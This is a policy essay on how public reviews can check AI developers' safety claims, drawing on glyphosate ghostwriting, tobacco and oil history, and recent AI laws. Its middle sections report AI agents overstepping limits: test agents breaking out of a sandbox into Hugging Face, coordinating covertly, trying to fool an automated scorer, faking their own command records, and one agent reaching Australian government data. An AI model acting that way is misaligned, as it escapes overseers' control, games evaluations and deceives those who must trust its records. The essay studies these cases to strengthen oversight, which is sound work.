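Company influence was much clearer in a review article from 2000, signed by three outside scientists, which found that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. In an email that came out during a lawsuit in 2017, a Monsanto employee proposed saving money on a new paper "by us doing the writing" and having outside experts edit and sign it. The employee recalled that the company had handled the 2000 article the same way. The journal retracted the article only in November 2025 (Retraction Watch, *Glyphosate safety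 article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court*, 2025), by which time other works had cited it 614 times. The editor also objected that the article's conclusions about cancer relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies, although other studies existed.

Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, replies that the article's acknowledgements named the company's scientists and their contributions. In *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argue that the journal should reverse its decision. The ghostwriting shows that a list of outside authors can conceal who wrote a review, and that readers may need a court case to find out, though it does not show that glyphosate causes cancer. Such lawsuits may become rarer in the United States. Inside Retail's *How has the US changed course on pesticides?* reports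 that the Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 in June 2026 that plaintiffs can't sue under state law over the lack of a cancer warning on the label.

Whether glyphosate causes cancer is still an open question. *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), a press release from the campaign group Center for Biological Diversity, reports that researchers at the US National Institutes of Health released three analyses in November 2026 that link glyphosate to cancer. The analyses are preprints and have not yet been peer reviewed. SEJ's *Federal Scientists Flag New Cancer Concerns With Common Herbicide* (2026) reports that health advocates and some researchers think the findings could increase pressure on the EPA. The agency planned to publish its updated assessment by the end of the year, and told The New Lede that it would not rely on the retracted article (*Citing “serious ethical concerns,”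 journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025).

### What regulators demand in return

Drug and pesticide regulators routinely use company data because they make companies pay for most of the testing, but they impose conditions that make the data easier to check. The two AI reviews had to be done mostly without these conditions.

| Condition | How it works for drugs or pesticides | What the AI reviews had |
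|---|---|---|
| Study registration | Companies list most clinical trials in a public register, so outsiders can notice missing results | No advance list of a developer's tests |
| Full reports | Regulators receive the methods and detailed results | Mainly system cards, which give selected results |
| Laboratory standards | Rules govern procedures, staff and record-keeping | No common standard for running the tests |
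| Inspection | Officials can visit laboratories or trial sites and examine records | No right to enter a company or see its records |
| Reanalysis | Regulators can recalculate results from the underlying data | Rarely possible from a published average |

Registration would help most with hidden results. In the invented example, a developer turned half its positives into negatives. If a developer was willing to withhold a result but not to lie about it, a register would let outsiders see that the result was missing, which they would not otherwise know. A published negative would again lower the chance of danger to 5.3%, while a missing result would raise it to 66.7%, the same as a published positive. AI developers could avoid publishing dangerous questions by sending their list of planned tests to a government institute in confidence.

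Full reports let reviewers reject bad studies as well as reinterpret good ones. The EU assessors excluded one company study of glyphosate because a virus had probably infected the mice. They excluded another because the report did not give the batch number or purity of the substance, so nobody could be sure what the laboratory had fed the rats. A system card that does not identify the model version or its safeguards leaves reviewers similarly unsure what the developer tested.

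Laboratory standards are useful but can favour companies. Pesticide regulators rely heavily on Good Laboratory Practice, rules meant to make testing consistent and reliable. *Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides* criticises regulators for giving little weight to sound published studies that don't follow these rules. A test can also be well documented but poorly chosen. If governments set a standard for AI testing that only the largest companies could afford to meet, they might exclude the outside research that could show the companies were wrong.

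Pesticide regulators also look for evidence beyond what the company submits. US law requires the EPA to re-evaluate glyphosate every 15 years. In August 2026 the agency invited comments on whether its search of the published research was complete (National Law Review, *EPA Releases Glyphosate Human Health Open Literature Search Document for Public Comment*, 2026). A month later it agreed to work with federal health agencies on gaps including commercial weedkillers and exposure at work (National Law Review, *EPA and HHS Announce New Scientific Partnership to Strengthen Glyphosate Review*, 2026). This was more than ten years after IARC's classification, so a review system can still be slow to fill gaps.

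Brundage and colleagues argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains, and that standards for how developers should work with outside assessors are still at an early stage. But governments can't simply copy the rules for pesticides. Glyphosate is the same chemical in every laboratory and has been on sale for decades, while an AI developer can replace a model within months. Several generations of models would come out during a test as long as the standard two-year study in rats. Publishing an AI test can also spoil it for later models, a problem that pesticide tests don't have.

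The reviewers' powers differ even more. A company that refuses to give the EPA required data risks losing permission to sell its pesticide. An AI developer asked for full results for the international or California report could refuse without risking a product licence.

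## What can a public review do with evidence that only the company holds?

A company can tell a review what it found without sharing its full results. It may publish the finding without the records behind it, or it may brief officials or reviewers on condition that they publish nothing. Outsiders can read a published claim, question it and look for evidence against it, but they may not know that a claim made in a confidential briefing exists.

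### A spying campaign seen in one company's records

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes hackers who used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack other organisations. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and published its findings on 13 November. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the hackers targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and automated 80–90% of the work with Claude. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies and other companies.

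A review could check parts of Anthropic's account without the company's help. The organisations that Anthropic notified have their own security logs, which may show whether anyone broke in. Intelligence agencies may have their own evidence about who the hackers were.

The figure of 80–90% is much harder to check, although it matters most for AI policy. An outsider would need the hackers' sessions with Claude, and a 13-page report can contain only a small sample of those. The outsider would also need to know what Anthropic counted. If Claude ran thousands of routine commands while people made the few decisions the attack depended on, it could have done 90% of the steps without coming close to running the operation alone. Anthropic, which sells AI, also advises defenders to use it.

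Bengio and colleagues rely on company security analyses like Anthropic's report for their statement that attackers use AI tools. A review could reasonably cite the report as evidence that the campaign took place. When the review describes how much of the campaign was automated, it should write something like "Anthropic estimates from its own records that Claude did 80–90% of the work", and add that nobody outside the company has confirmed the estimate.

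### What outside investigators saw after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its own AI agents on hacking tasks when they broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a 37-page account on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published 91 pages on the same day, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

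In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used this message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

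The investigation changed the public account of why the agents did it. In July, Fortune (2026) had reported that they were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR found that they had already worked out how to generate the flags and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer, but 89 also wanted solutions or records of other attempts, so the earlier explanation was partly right. An AI model made these classifications, and METR did not have time to check them in detail.

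METR also recorded how its evidence grew. Two of its staff and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits.

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | Message-board entries available | Share of relevant agent activity captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then 1.2 million | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | Roughly 30%, by OpenAI's later estimate |
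| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A little over 90% |

To check how complete the transcripts were, METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. On the second visit, METR could trace only three of the 15 sampled messages about the attack, though OpenAI later traced six. With the final set of transcripts, METR found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and linked six more to agents in the set.

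OpenAI had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit it used a simpler rule, selecting any agent that had used the message board during the test. METR learned only then that agents had tampered with their own records, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. An honest investigator who had stopped after the first visit would have missed this tampering, which METR found in at least 96 transcripts, all of them small trials.

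The investigators could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They could request data from OpenAI's systems but not search for it themselves. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation of such an incident requires both running the models and searching the training data. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some details about the model's training from the published report.

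OpenAI also set the dates the investigation could cover. Its own safeguards, its handling of the incident and its planned fixes were out of scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement, and it allowed METR to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. METR had used more than 100 in its private report. METR says that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

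The investigators needed those models because many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack. METR caught Sol making mistakes and sometimes taking the attackers' point of view uncritically. METR noticed no lies but could not rule them out.

METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims, so readers have only the company's word for some of the most important events. OpenAI says that around 26 May one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to another ExploitGym run, and they advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI resumed cyber testing on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had gained administrator-level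 control of the package store. These admissions embarrass the company, so they are probably true, but readers can't tell from them whether there were other warnings. A government deciding whether OpenAI can supervise its own tests would need to know about any other warnings more than about the agents' motives.

Hugging Face had its own records. Forlini notes that Hugging Face's report on the attack included code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's was almost all text. Hugging Face said it had cut off the agents on 13 July, and the transcripts METR read support that date. Because the two companies had different records and different interests, their agreement on the date is stronger evidence than either company's statement alone.

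### OpenAI and Anthropic before the Australian Parliament

In August, while reviewing its other training incidents after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI discovered that an agent had got into an Australian government website. The agent had accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system, on 18 June. OpenAI did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised on 6 October at a public hearing of a parliamentary committee on AI.

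Politicians run the inquiry, so it is not a commissioned review, but its members also depended on the company for evidence. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email.

Public questioning produced some useful answers. Kwon said that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and he accepted that this was a mistake. He also said that OpenAI knew of no further cases involving Australian websites. The committee could hardly check that itself, since OpenAI was using about 7,000 processors to search some 50 petabytes of data for incidents, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day.

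Anthropic gave similar evidence. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, said the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The committee also needed to know how likely the search was to detect a breach. If there had been three breaches and the search had an independent 90% chance of catching each one, it would miss all three only 0.1% of the time. With a 30% chance of catching each, it would miss all three 34% of the time.

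A search can easily miss more than its operators think. METR's first search for deception in the Hugging Face transcripts missed the faked commands. Anthropic could test its own search by planting, say, 100 realistic examples among the transcripts and reporting how many it found. The committee would learn far more from that result than from the size of the search, and Anthropic would not have to reveal any customer's conversations.

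Democrats in the US House of Representatives also questioned OpenAI about the agents. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company replied but did not send its logs. One of the Democrats, Greg Casar, called the refusal deeply concerning.

### What is known about private briefings

Companies tell governments some things in private. Anthropic shared its espionage findings with agencies, which may therefore know more than its public report contains. But a "confidential briefing" can also be about something much less important. In August 2025 OpenAI sent Australia's industry department an email with that subject line, saying that it would announce an Australian office four days later. DISR (2026) later released the email under freedom-of-information law.

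Neither example involves a review receiving unpublished test results. Bengio and colleagues say that outside experts read early drafts of the international report, and that the advisory panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups then commented on a combined draft. Their description doesn't mention confidential briefings, though some may have taken place.

Private information could also influence a review through these ordinary channels. A reviewer from a developer might tell the writers that a sentence about AI capabilities is out of date, but not be free to explain how they know. The writers would then have to decide whether to soften the sentence based on evidence they could not cite. The secretariat is another possible channel, since nine of its members come from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before release. The list of contributors does not show whether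 any of the nine had seen test results.

A review could clear this up with a short note in its methods section on whether the authors or secretariat received unpublished results, from which companies and on what subjects, and whether the results changed the text. If they received none, one sentence would be enough.

### Five ways to handle a confidential result

Suppose a developer tells a review's authors in confidence that an unreleased model did much better on a test of biological weapons knowledge than any published model. The authors can't print the score, but they have at least five options.

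The review's authors could exclude the company's result. The advantage is that readers could then trace every claim in the review to a public source. But the authors can't forget what they have heard, and it may affect which published studies they emphasise. If they intend to exclude private evidence, it would be better to refuse the briefing. Exclusion can also make the review misleadingly reassuring, because the authors might describe the evidence as "mixed" while knowing of a result that would worry any minister who saw it.

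The authors can also treat the briefing as a lead and look for public evidence of the same thing. This works well when someone else has relevant records. OpenAI's email about Medicare, for example, gave the Australian government a reason to examine its own systems. For an unreleased model, there may be no other records, or only those of testers who have also promised secrecy. The company also chooses which leads to give, so the authors should look just as hard for evidence against its claim, and say in the review that a briefing prompted the search.

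A government institute could combine results from several companies and publish them without naming the models. This suits a question about the whole field, such as whether models are getting better at biology. But with so few leading developers, individual results are hard to keep secret. If an institute publishes an average of 60% for two developers, the one that scored 80% can work out that its rival scored 40%. An average can also hide the model that matters most. Scores of 20%, 20% and 95% average only 45%, so a government that saw only the average would not know that one model was close to perfect. Publishing the highest score and the number of models tested would be more useful.

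Combined results are much more convincing if the institute ran the tests. If it only collected the companies' figures, it would be adding a government's name to the same evidence. The institute would also have to explain its methods. One chart in METR's report shows when the agents' computing environments crashed and restarted, but OpenAI removed the totals and the method. METR also says it may have rounded the numbers in a way it is deliberately not describing. As a result, readers can see that the restarts came in waves but can learn little else from the chart.

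A restricted annex would let officials read the score, the test conditions and perhaps the questions. It is the best place for details that could help someone make a weapon, but deciding who may read it is difficult. The international report's advisory panel includes nominees from China and several US allies. Companies would be unlikely to send all those governments evidence about Chinese state hackers, and limiting the annex to some of them would undermine the purpose of a shared evidence base. A single state such as California would have fewer readers to vet, but its legislators have to defend their votes in public. Reviewers would also need legal advice before promising secrecy, because freedom-of-information laws may apply to the annex. They should identify any public conclusions that depend on it.

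Finally, the review could send someone with permission to see the records, who would state publicly whether the records support the company's claim. The statement has to be specific. OpenAI says that it engaged the security company CrowdStrike "to validate key findings" about the Hugging Face attack. Readers can't tell from that sentence which findings CrowdStrike examined or whether it disagreed with any. METR explained what it had seen, how OpenAI had selected that material, what was missing and who could edit the report, so readers can judge how far to rely on it.

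For the biology result, a useful statement might read: "We saw the complete results of all five runs, which used a version of the model without safeguards. The average was higher than any published score. We did not see the questions, and the company has not tested whether the model helps people in a laboratory." This would give a government most of what it needs without helping an attacker.

One cleared reader could perhaps check a test score this way in an afternoon, but not an incident with 1,300 long transcripts. The reader also needs to be free to report what the company withheld. In early August METR asked OpenAI for broader data. OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing set because, it said, collecting the rest would take much longer. METR agreed on condition that it could describe the gaps, and wrote in its next draft that it had seen only a minority of the relevant activity.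 Five days later OpenAI invited METR back to study a fuller set, probably in part because METR might publish that limitation.

I don't expect every review to have the time or money for this, so authors should start by following leads and ask for an outside reader only when a private result would change an important conclusion.

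## What does "trust but verify" ask of governments, and what have they enacted?

METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI invited it in, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from its report. Bommasani and colleagues want governments to depend less on such goodwill. The California report calls its approach "trust but verify": governments draw on developers' expertise but make sure others can check their claims. Since the report came out in June 2025, three American states have passed laws on advanced AI, the European Union has gained the power to test models itself, and six companies have signed a voluntary accord at the White House. None of these measures gives the people writing a commissioned review a right to see a developer's full results.

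### Why disclosure isn't enough

Developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do, but they can disclose only what they know. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the technology is too new, and is spreading too fast, for developers alone to understand its risks. A company can also mislead people about what its published evidence means. Governments therefore need rules on disclosure and a way for outsiders to check what companies disclose.

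Bommasani and colleagues expect careful developers to benefit too. If outsiders confirm that a company follows good safety practices, it may face fewer lawsuits, and competitors that don't do the same will look worse. The researchers call this a "race to the top", but it works only if somebody rewards the better company, and a customer choosing a programming assistant may never look at an audit.

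### Tobacco and oil

The California report uses two industries, including tobacco, to show what can happen without outside checks. By the 1950s, several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and in 1954 the American Cancer Society found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Tobacco companies confirmed the harm in their own research but paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. When the government first required a warning on cigarette packs in 1966, the companies lobbied to keep it to a single line. They also opposed a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the packs.

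Much of this came out only through lawsuits. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general for an estimated $200–240 billion over the first 25 years.

The energy industry also had early warnings. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. A Stanford engineer later told the industry's task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months after that, in 1980, the institute published a booklet that played down the risks. Bommasani and colleagues believe that independent assessment could have helped governments make better decisions.

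The two cases support disclosure better than they support that conclusion. In both, outsiders had already found the danger. The studies on smoking were public, and the oil companies' internal projections agreed with those of academics. Governments lacked the companies' admission that their own scientists agreed, and perhaps also the will to act.

Outside checks may matter more for AI than they did for tobacco. Researchers could compare smokers with non-smokers without a cigarette company's permission, but they can't test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them.

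The working group received more than 60 submissions on its March draft. Some objected that AI companies are more cooperative than tobacco and fossil fuel companies, since they publish system cards and safety frameworks and invite people to look for flaws. In the final version, Bommasani and colleagues say that they are not comparing the industries' motives, and that it is not yet known whether the AI companies will keep their public commitments.

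This disclaimer is fair, but the comparison applies to AI developers even if their motives are good, because they know more than the public about products they profit from. A cooperative company can also stop cooperating when the questions become uncomfortable. OpenAI, for example, did not send its logs to the members of Congress who questioned it about the Hugging Face attack.

Bommasani and colleagues don't fully follow their own advice, because much of their evidence that AI risks had grown comes from system cards they had not verified. They had little independent evidence to use in early 2025, and that shortage is a good argument for their proposals.

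### Three strengths that rarely come together

Bommasani and colleagues see three advantages in third parties: scale, diversity and independence. Diversity matters because people in other fields and places may notice harms that the companies' staff would miss.

Few testers offer all three. Thousands of volunteers can test the version on sale, but the few organisations that get more access usually sign an agreement first, as METR did, which ties them to the developer by contract. A government therefore needs volunteers to find unexpected problems in products and specialists to check the results that volunteers can't reproduce.

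Specialists may be hard to find. Several commenters told the working group that third-party evaluation was immature and lacked standards, and that evaluators had trouble getting access to models. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that states could use the expertise of federal AI institutions, which would help a state with few specialists of its own.

The disclosures that Bommasani and colleagues want about testers' pay and constraints would take almost no effort and would let readers distinguish a third-party evaluation from a contractor's work. But they wouldn't make the tester more independent. If a company discloses that it paid for a test and could veto the report, readers know to be cautious but still don't know what, if anything, the company removed.

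### Protecting testers and employees

Volunteers often have access to a model, but the developer's terms of service may forbid them to test its safety. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, meaning a promise or law that protects people who test in good faith. Bommasani and colleagues support the idea and compare it to protections for people who look for security flaws in ordinary software.

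A safe harbour needs conditions, because an attacker could also claim to be doing research. Bommasani and colleagues want rules on which models people may test and how much notice they should give the developer before publishing a flaw. They also want a way to warn other developers, since a trick that gets round one model's safeguards often works on others. A safe harbour would help people test public models, but it would not oblige a company to open its records or provide an unreleased model.

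Employees can sometimes reveal what outsiders can't see. In 2024, a group of current and former staff at leading AI companies, along with other researchers, signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public about AI risks. Many whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal conduct. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a company could release a model in violation of its own safety policy without breaking any law, and suggest that governments consider also protecting good-faith reports of risk. Governments would also have to decide whether to cover contractors, which would bring in more witnesses but require more reporting channels.

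Whistleblowers are useful to a commissioned review mainly as a source of leads. An employee might say that a company ran five tests and published three, and the reviewers could then ask the company about the other two. But reviewers can't count on a whistleblower coming forward, and one employee may know only part of what happened.

### Could transparency become a substitute for action?

Some scholars worry about "transparency washing", in which companies disclose more but nothing else changes. A developer could publish a long system card every few months and cite it as a reason to reject stricter rules.

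Bommasani and colleagues reply that information is more likely to lead to action if it is public, because journalists, researchers and campaigners can use it as well as officials. They also recommend clear standards for disclosure and a plan for how the government will analyse the information and base decisions on it. The plan is the important part because, if officials haven't decided what they would do about a bad result, a developer can disclose one and carry on as before.

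Other commenters worried about too much disclosure and asked the working group to consider its drawbacks and the use of private or redacted reports. Bommasani and colleagues answer that AI companies could disclose much more without sacrificing security or trade secrets. Companies have already produced much of the information for their own use, and their competitors may know some of it. This argument is convincing for basic facts, such as how many times a developer ran a test, but less so for the questions in a biological weapons test. The report itself says that companies should disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully.

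The First Amendment also limits what governments in the United States can make companies disclose, because it protects them from some forms of compelled speech. Courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A test score and the test conditions would probably fit that description better than a company's opinion on whether its model is dangerous. They are also more useful to a reviewer, who can form an independent opinion from them.

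### California

California's first major law after the report was SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025. An earlier version that year would have required annual outside audits of large developers, but the signed law does not. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, SB 53 requires certain developers to publish their safety frameworks, report some critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers who report serious risks. The law therefore adopted the report's ideas on disclosure and whistleblowers.

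On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that they regulate the people who conduct audits. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, despite the title of the CBS article. From January 2029, anyone who offers a "covered AI audit" in the state must register. Auditors can also apply for a government credential as Independent Verification Organizations.

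AB 1405 sets fairly strict independence rules for auditors. They can't check their own earlier work or take on a job if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to affect their judgement. They also can't assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past 12 months. Officials would still have to decide some hard cases, such as whether free access to a developer's models, which METR had for its Hugging Face investigation, could impair an auditor's objectivity.

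A covered audit also has a narrow purpose. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that both laws define it as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could confirm that a developer followed its testing procedure without finding out whether the result was correct.

Companies have one reason to volunteer for an audit. Under one of the laws, according to Mondaq, an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability for harm caused by AI. The safe harbour in the California report instead protects the people who test models, and Bommasani and colleagues distinguish their proposal from protections for developers.

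The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the laws because they would create special rules for California while national and international standards were still developing. The complaint is partly fair, since commenters told the working group that standards were lacking. But auditors must refer to existing standards, including those of the International Organization for Standardization, when they register, and this should reduce the problem. OpenAI supported both laws, according to Xinhua, and called on Congress to make safety requirements mandatory.

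Newsom went further on 18 September with an executive order that brings some of the deadlines forward by about a year. In it, he asks a group of experts how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws and raises the possibility of placing verification organisations inside leading AI companies. According to Mondaq, this suggests that the September laws may be only a starting point. For now, reviewers commissioned by a government would still have to ask a developer for the results of any voluntary audit.

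### Illinois and New York

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026. The law firm Cooley (2026) suggests the act may begin a new phase of AI regulation, in which governments require third-party verification as well as disclosure.

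The strictest rules apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and develop frontier models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The revenue test is useful because officials can check a company's revenue more easily than the amount of computing it used. Bommasani and colleagues warn that if companies alone decide whether a law applies to them, many may decide that it doesn't, as happened under an earlier AI rule in New York.

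From 1 January 2028, these developers must have an annual audit of whether they comply with the law's requirements for safety frameworks. Each developer hires its own auditor. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill as it passed in May, the auditor's pay may not depend on the results, and the auditor gets unredacted materials. The pay rule removes the most obvious incentive to write a favourable report, but an auditor may still hope that the company will hire it again next year.

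The Illinois law calls for an "independent third party", but the developer hires the auditor, so the audit is a second-party evaluation. The law does require the auditor to be independent, a duty many existing evaluators don't have. A review that cites an Illinois audit should still mention who paid for it.

The audit also checks compliance with a framework that the developer wrote. The law lists subjects the framework must cover, including how the company assesses catastrophic risks, but gives the company a lot of freedom in how to cover them. A compliance auditor could confirm, for example, that Anthropic had run its 2025 biology trial as planned and applied its uplift limit correctly, without showing whether the limit was sensible or the trial groups were large enough.

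Results become public only in part. Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, says that developers must publish a summary and a redacted audit report within 30 days and send them to the state. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says that no state body has an explicit right to see an unredacted copy. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the law also exempts some information from freedom-of-information requests.

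Developers must at least keep each full report for as long as they use the model and for five years afterwards. A court might later order a company to hand the report over. The tobacco cases show that documents can still be valuable decades after a company wrote them, but a report released that late would not help someone writing a review this year.

Reviewers will also get some information from the reports that developers must publish before releasing a new model. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), these reports summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far third-party evaluators took part. This is close to what the California report proposed, but knowing that evaluators took part is less useful than knowing what the company let them see or say.

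The law also narrows the gap in whistleblower protection. Because a large developer must now put its safety framework into practice, ignoring the framework can break the law. An employee who reports such a violation in good faith is protected from retaliation.

Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The larger fine is 0.6% of the minimum revenue that brings a company under the audit rule, so a big developer might find it cheaper to pay than to delay a release.

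New York's RAISE Act requires no such audit. When the California report came out, Bommasani and colleagues listed New York and Illinois as states considering annual third-party audits, but according to Latham & Watkins, neither New York nor California now has an equivalent to the Illinois requirement. Skadden says the Illinois law otherwise generally follows the New York and California laws. A review can therefore use what developers publish under New York's law, but there will be no required audit to check their claims against.

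### The European Union

The EU has gone further than the American states by letting officials test models. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models that may pose a "systemic risk". By default, these are models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission can evaluate a model if the developer's documents aren't enough to show whether it complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can do the testing itself or appoint independent experts, and can request access through an API or other means, including source code. Bommasani and colleagues also describe a scientific panel that can alert the Commission to models that fall below the computing threshold but may still be risky.

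The Commission chooses the experts, so they don't need to please the developer to get more work. A developer that refuses access also risks a much larger fine than in Illinois, up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

The Act does not require the Commission to publish what it finds, and officials must protect trade secrets. The international report's advisory panel includes an EU nominee, but that person has no right to pass on confidential results. Unless the Commission publishes a summary, the people writing a review might not even learn that an evaluation had taken place.

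The EU also published a Code of Practice in July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model that may pose a systemic risk. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce such risks, which leaves them some room to publish very little. They must normally use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that can't find anyone qualified.

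The Code comes closer than the American laws to the safe harbour that researchers asked for. Signatories agree to give some outside evaluators free access to a model after its release. They also agree not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing the results, if the evaluators follow certain rules. But the developer selects the evaluators, so these promises don't cover everyone who might want to test a model.

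| Measure | Must results be published? | May an outsider test the model? | Who chooses and pays the outsider? | Could a commissioned review see the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety frameworks, yes; no audit to publish | No new right to do so | No outside audit required | Only what developers publish |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No audit required | An audit covers compliance with state law | The company, if it wants an audit | If the company shares them |
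| Illinois SB 315 | A summary and a redacted report | An audit covers compliance with the law's framework rules | The developer | The published version |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit to publish | No new right to do so | No outside audit required | Only what developers publish |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries, where needed for safety | Yes, with exceptions | The developer chooses; access after release is free | Published summaries |
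| EU AI Act, Article 92 | No | Yes, for the Commission or its experts | The Commission chooses | If the Commission publishes or shares them |

Illinois will give reviewers more to read, while the EU can get evidence that depends less on the developer. A government could get both by choosing the testers itself and publishing what they tested and concluded, without the dangerous details. It could also let a few reviewers with security clearance read the full findings.

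The Illinois audits won't help reviewers for some time. If the international report keeps to its yearly schedule, its early 2029 edition will probably be the first that can use a full year of them.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The one-page accord is not a law, but it commits the companies to four layers of checks: they will monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside "auditor or evaluator", and have an independent committee of the board oversee the results.

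Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or specify how to test a model. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, so the companies being audited will help decide what counts as a good audit.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the same firm that helped it design its controls, or ask for an audit so narrow that it left out the main risks. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from a requirement for accredited assessors, but her criticism is easy to confirm because the accord's commitment on outside assessment is a single sentence. AB 1405 would prevent a registered auditor from checking its own earlier work, but it covers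 audits for compliance with state law. A company could therefore probably hire an unregistered firm to meet its promise under the accord.

The outside assessor's task is also limited. The assessor judges whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The assessor might test the model to find out, but the accord does not require the company to allow it. The company chooses the assessor and presumably pays. The assessor reports to the board committee, and the accord doesn't mention publishing anything.

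Signing the accord could still change what companies do. A board that receives a written report of a problem will find it harder to claim later that it did not know. The signatories also accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which legislators could quote if the companies oppose a similar bill. But a company that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty under the accord, and outsiders may not find out, because they won't see the reports.

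Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord with Trump's June order, which set up a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before release. Trump described the new approach as "self-policing". On 4 October he also announced a federal task force due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. The accord does not require the six companies to share their auditors' findings with the task force.

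## What access does an outside checker need?

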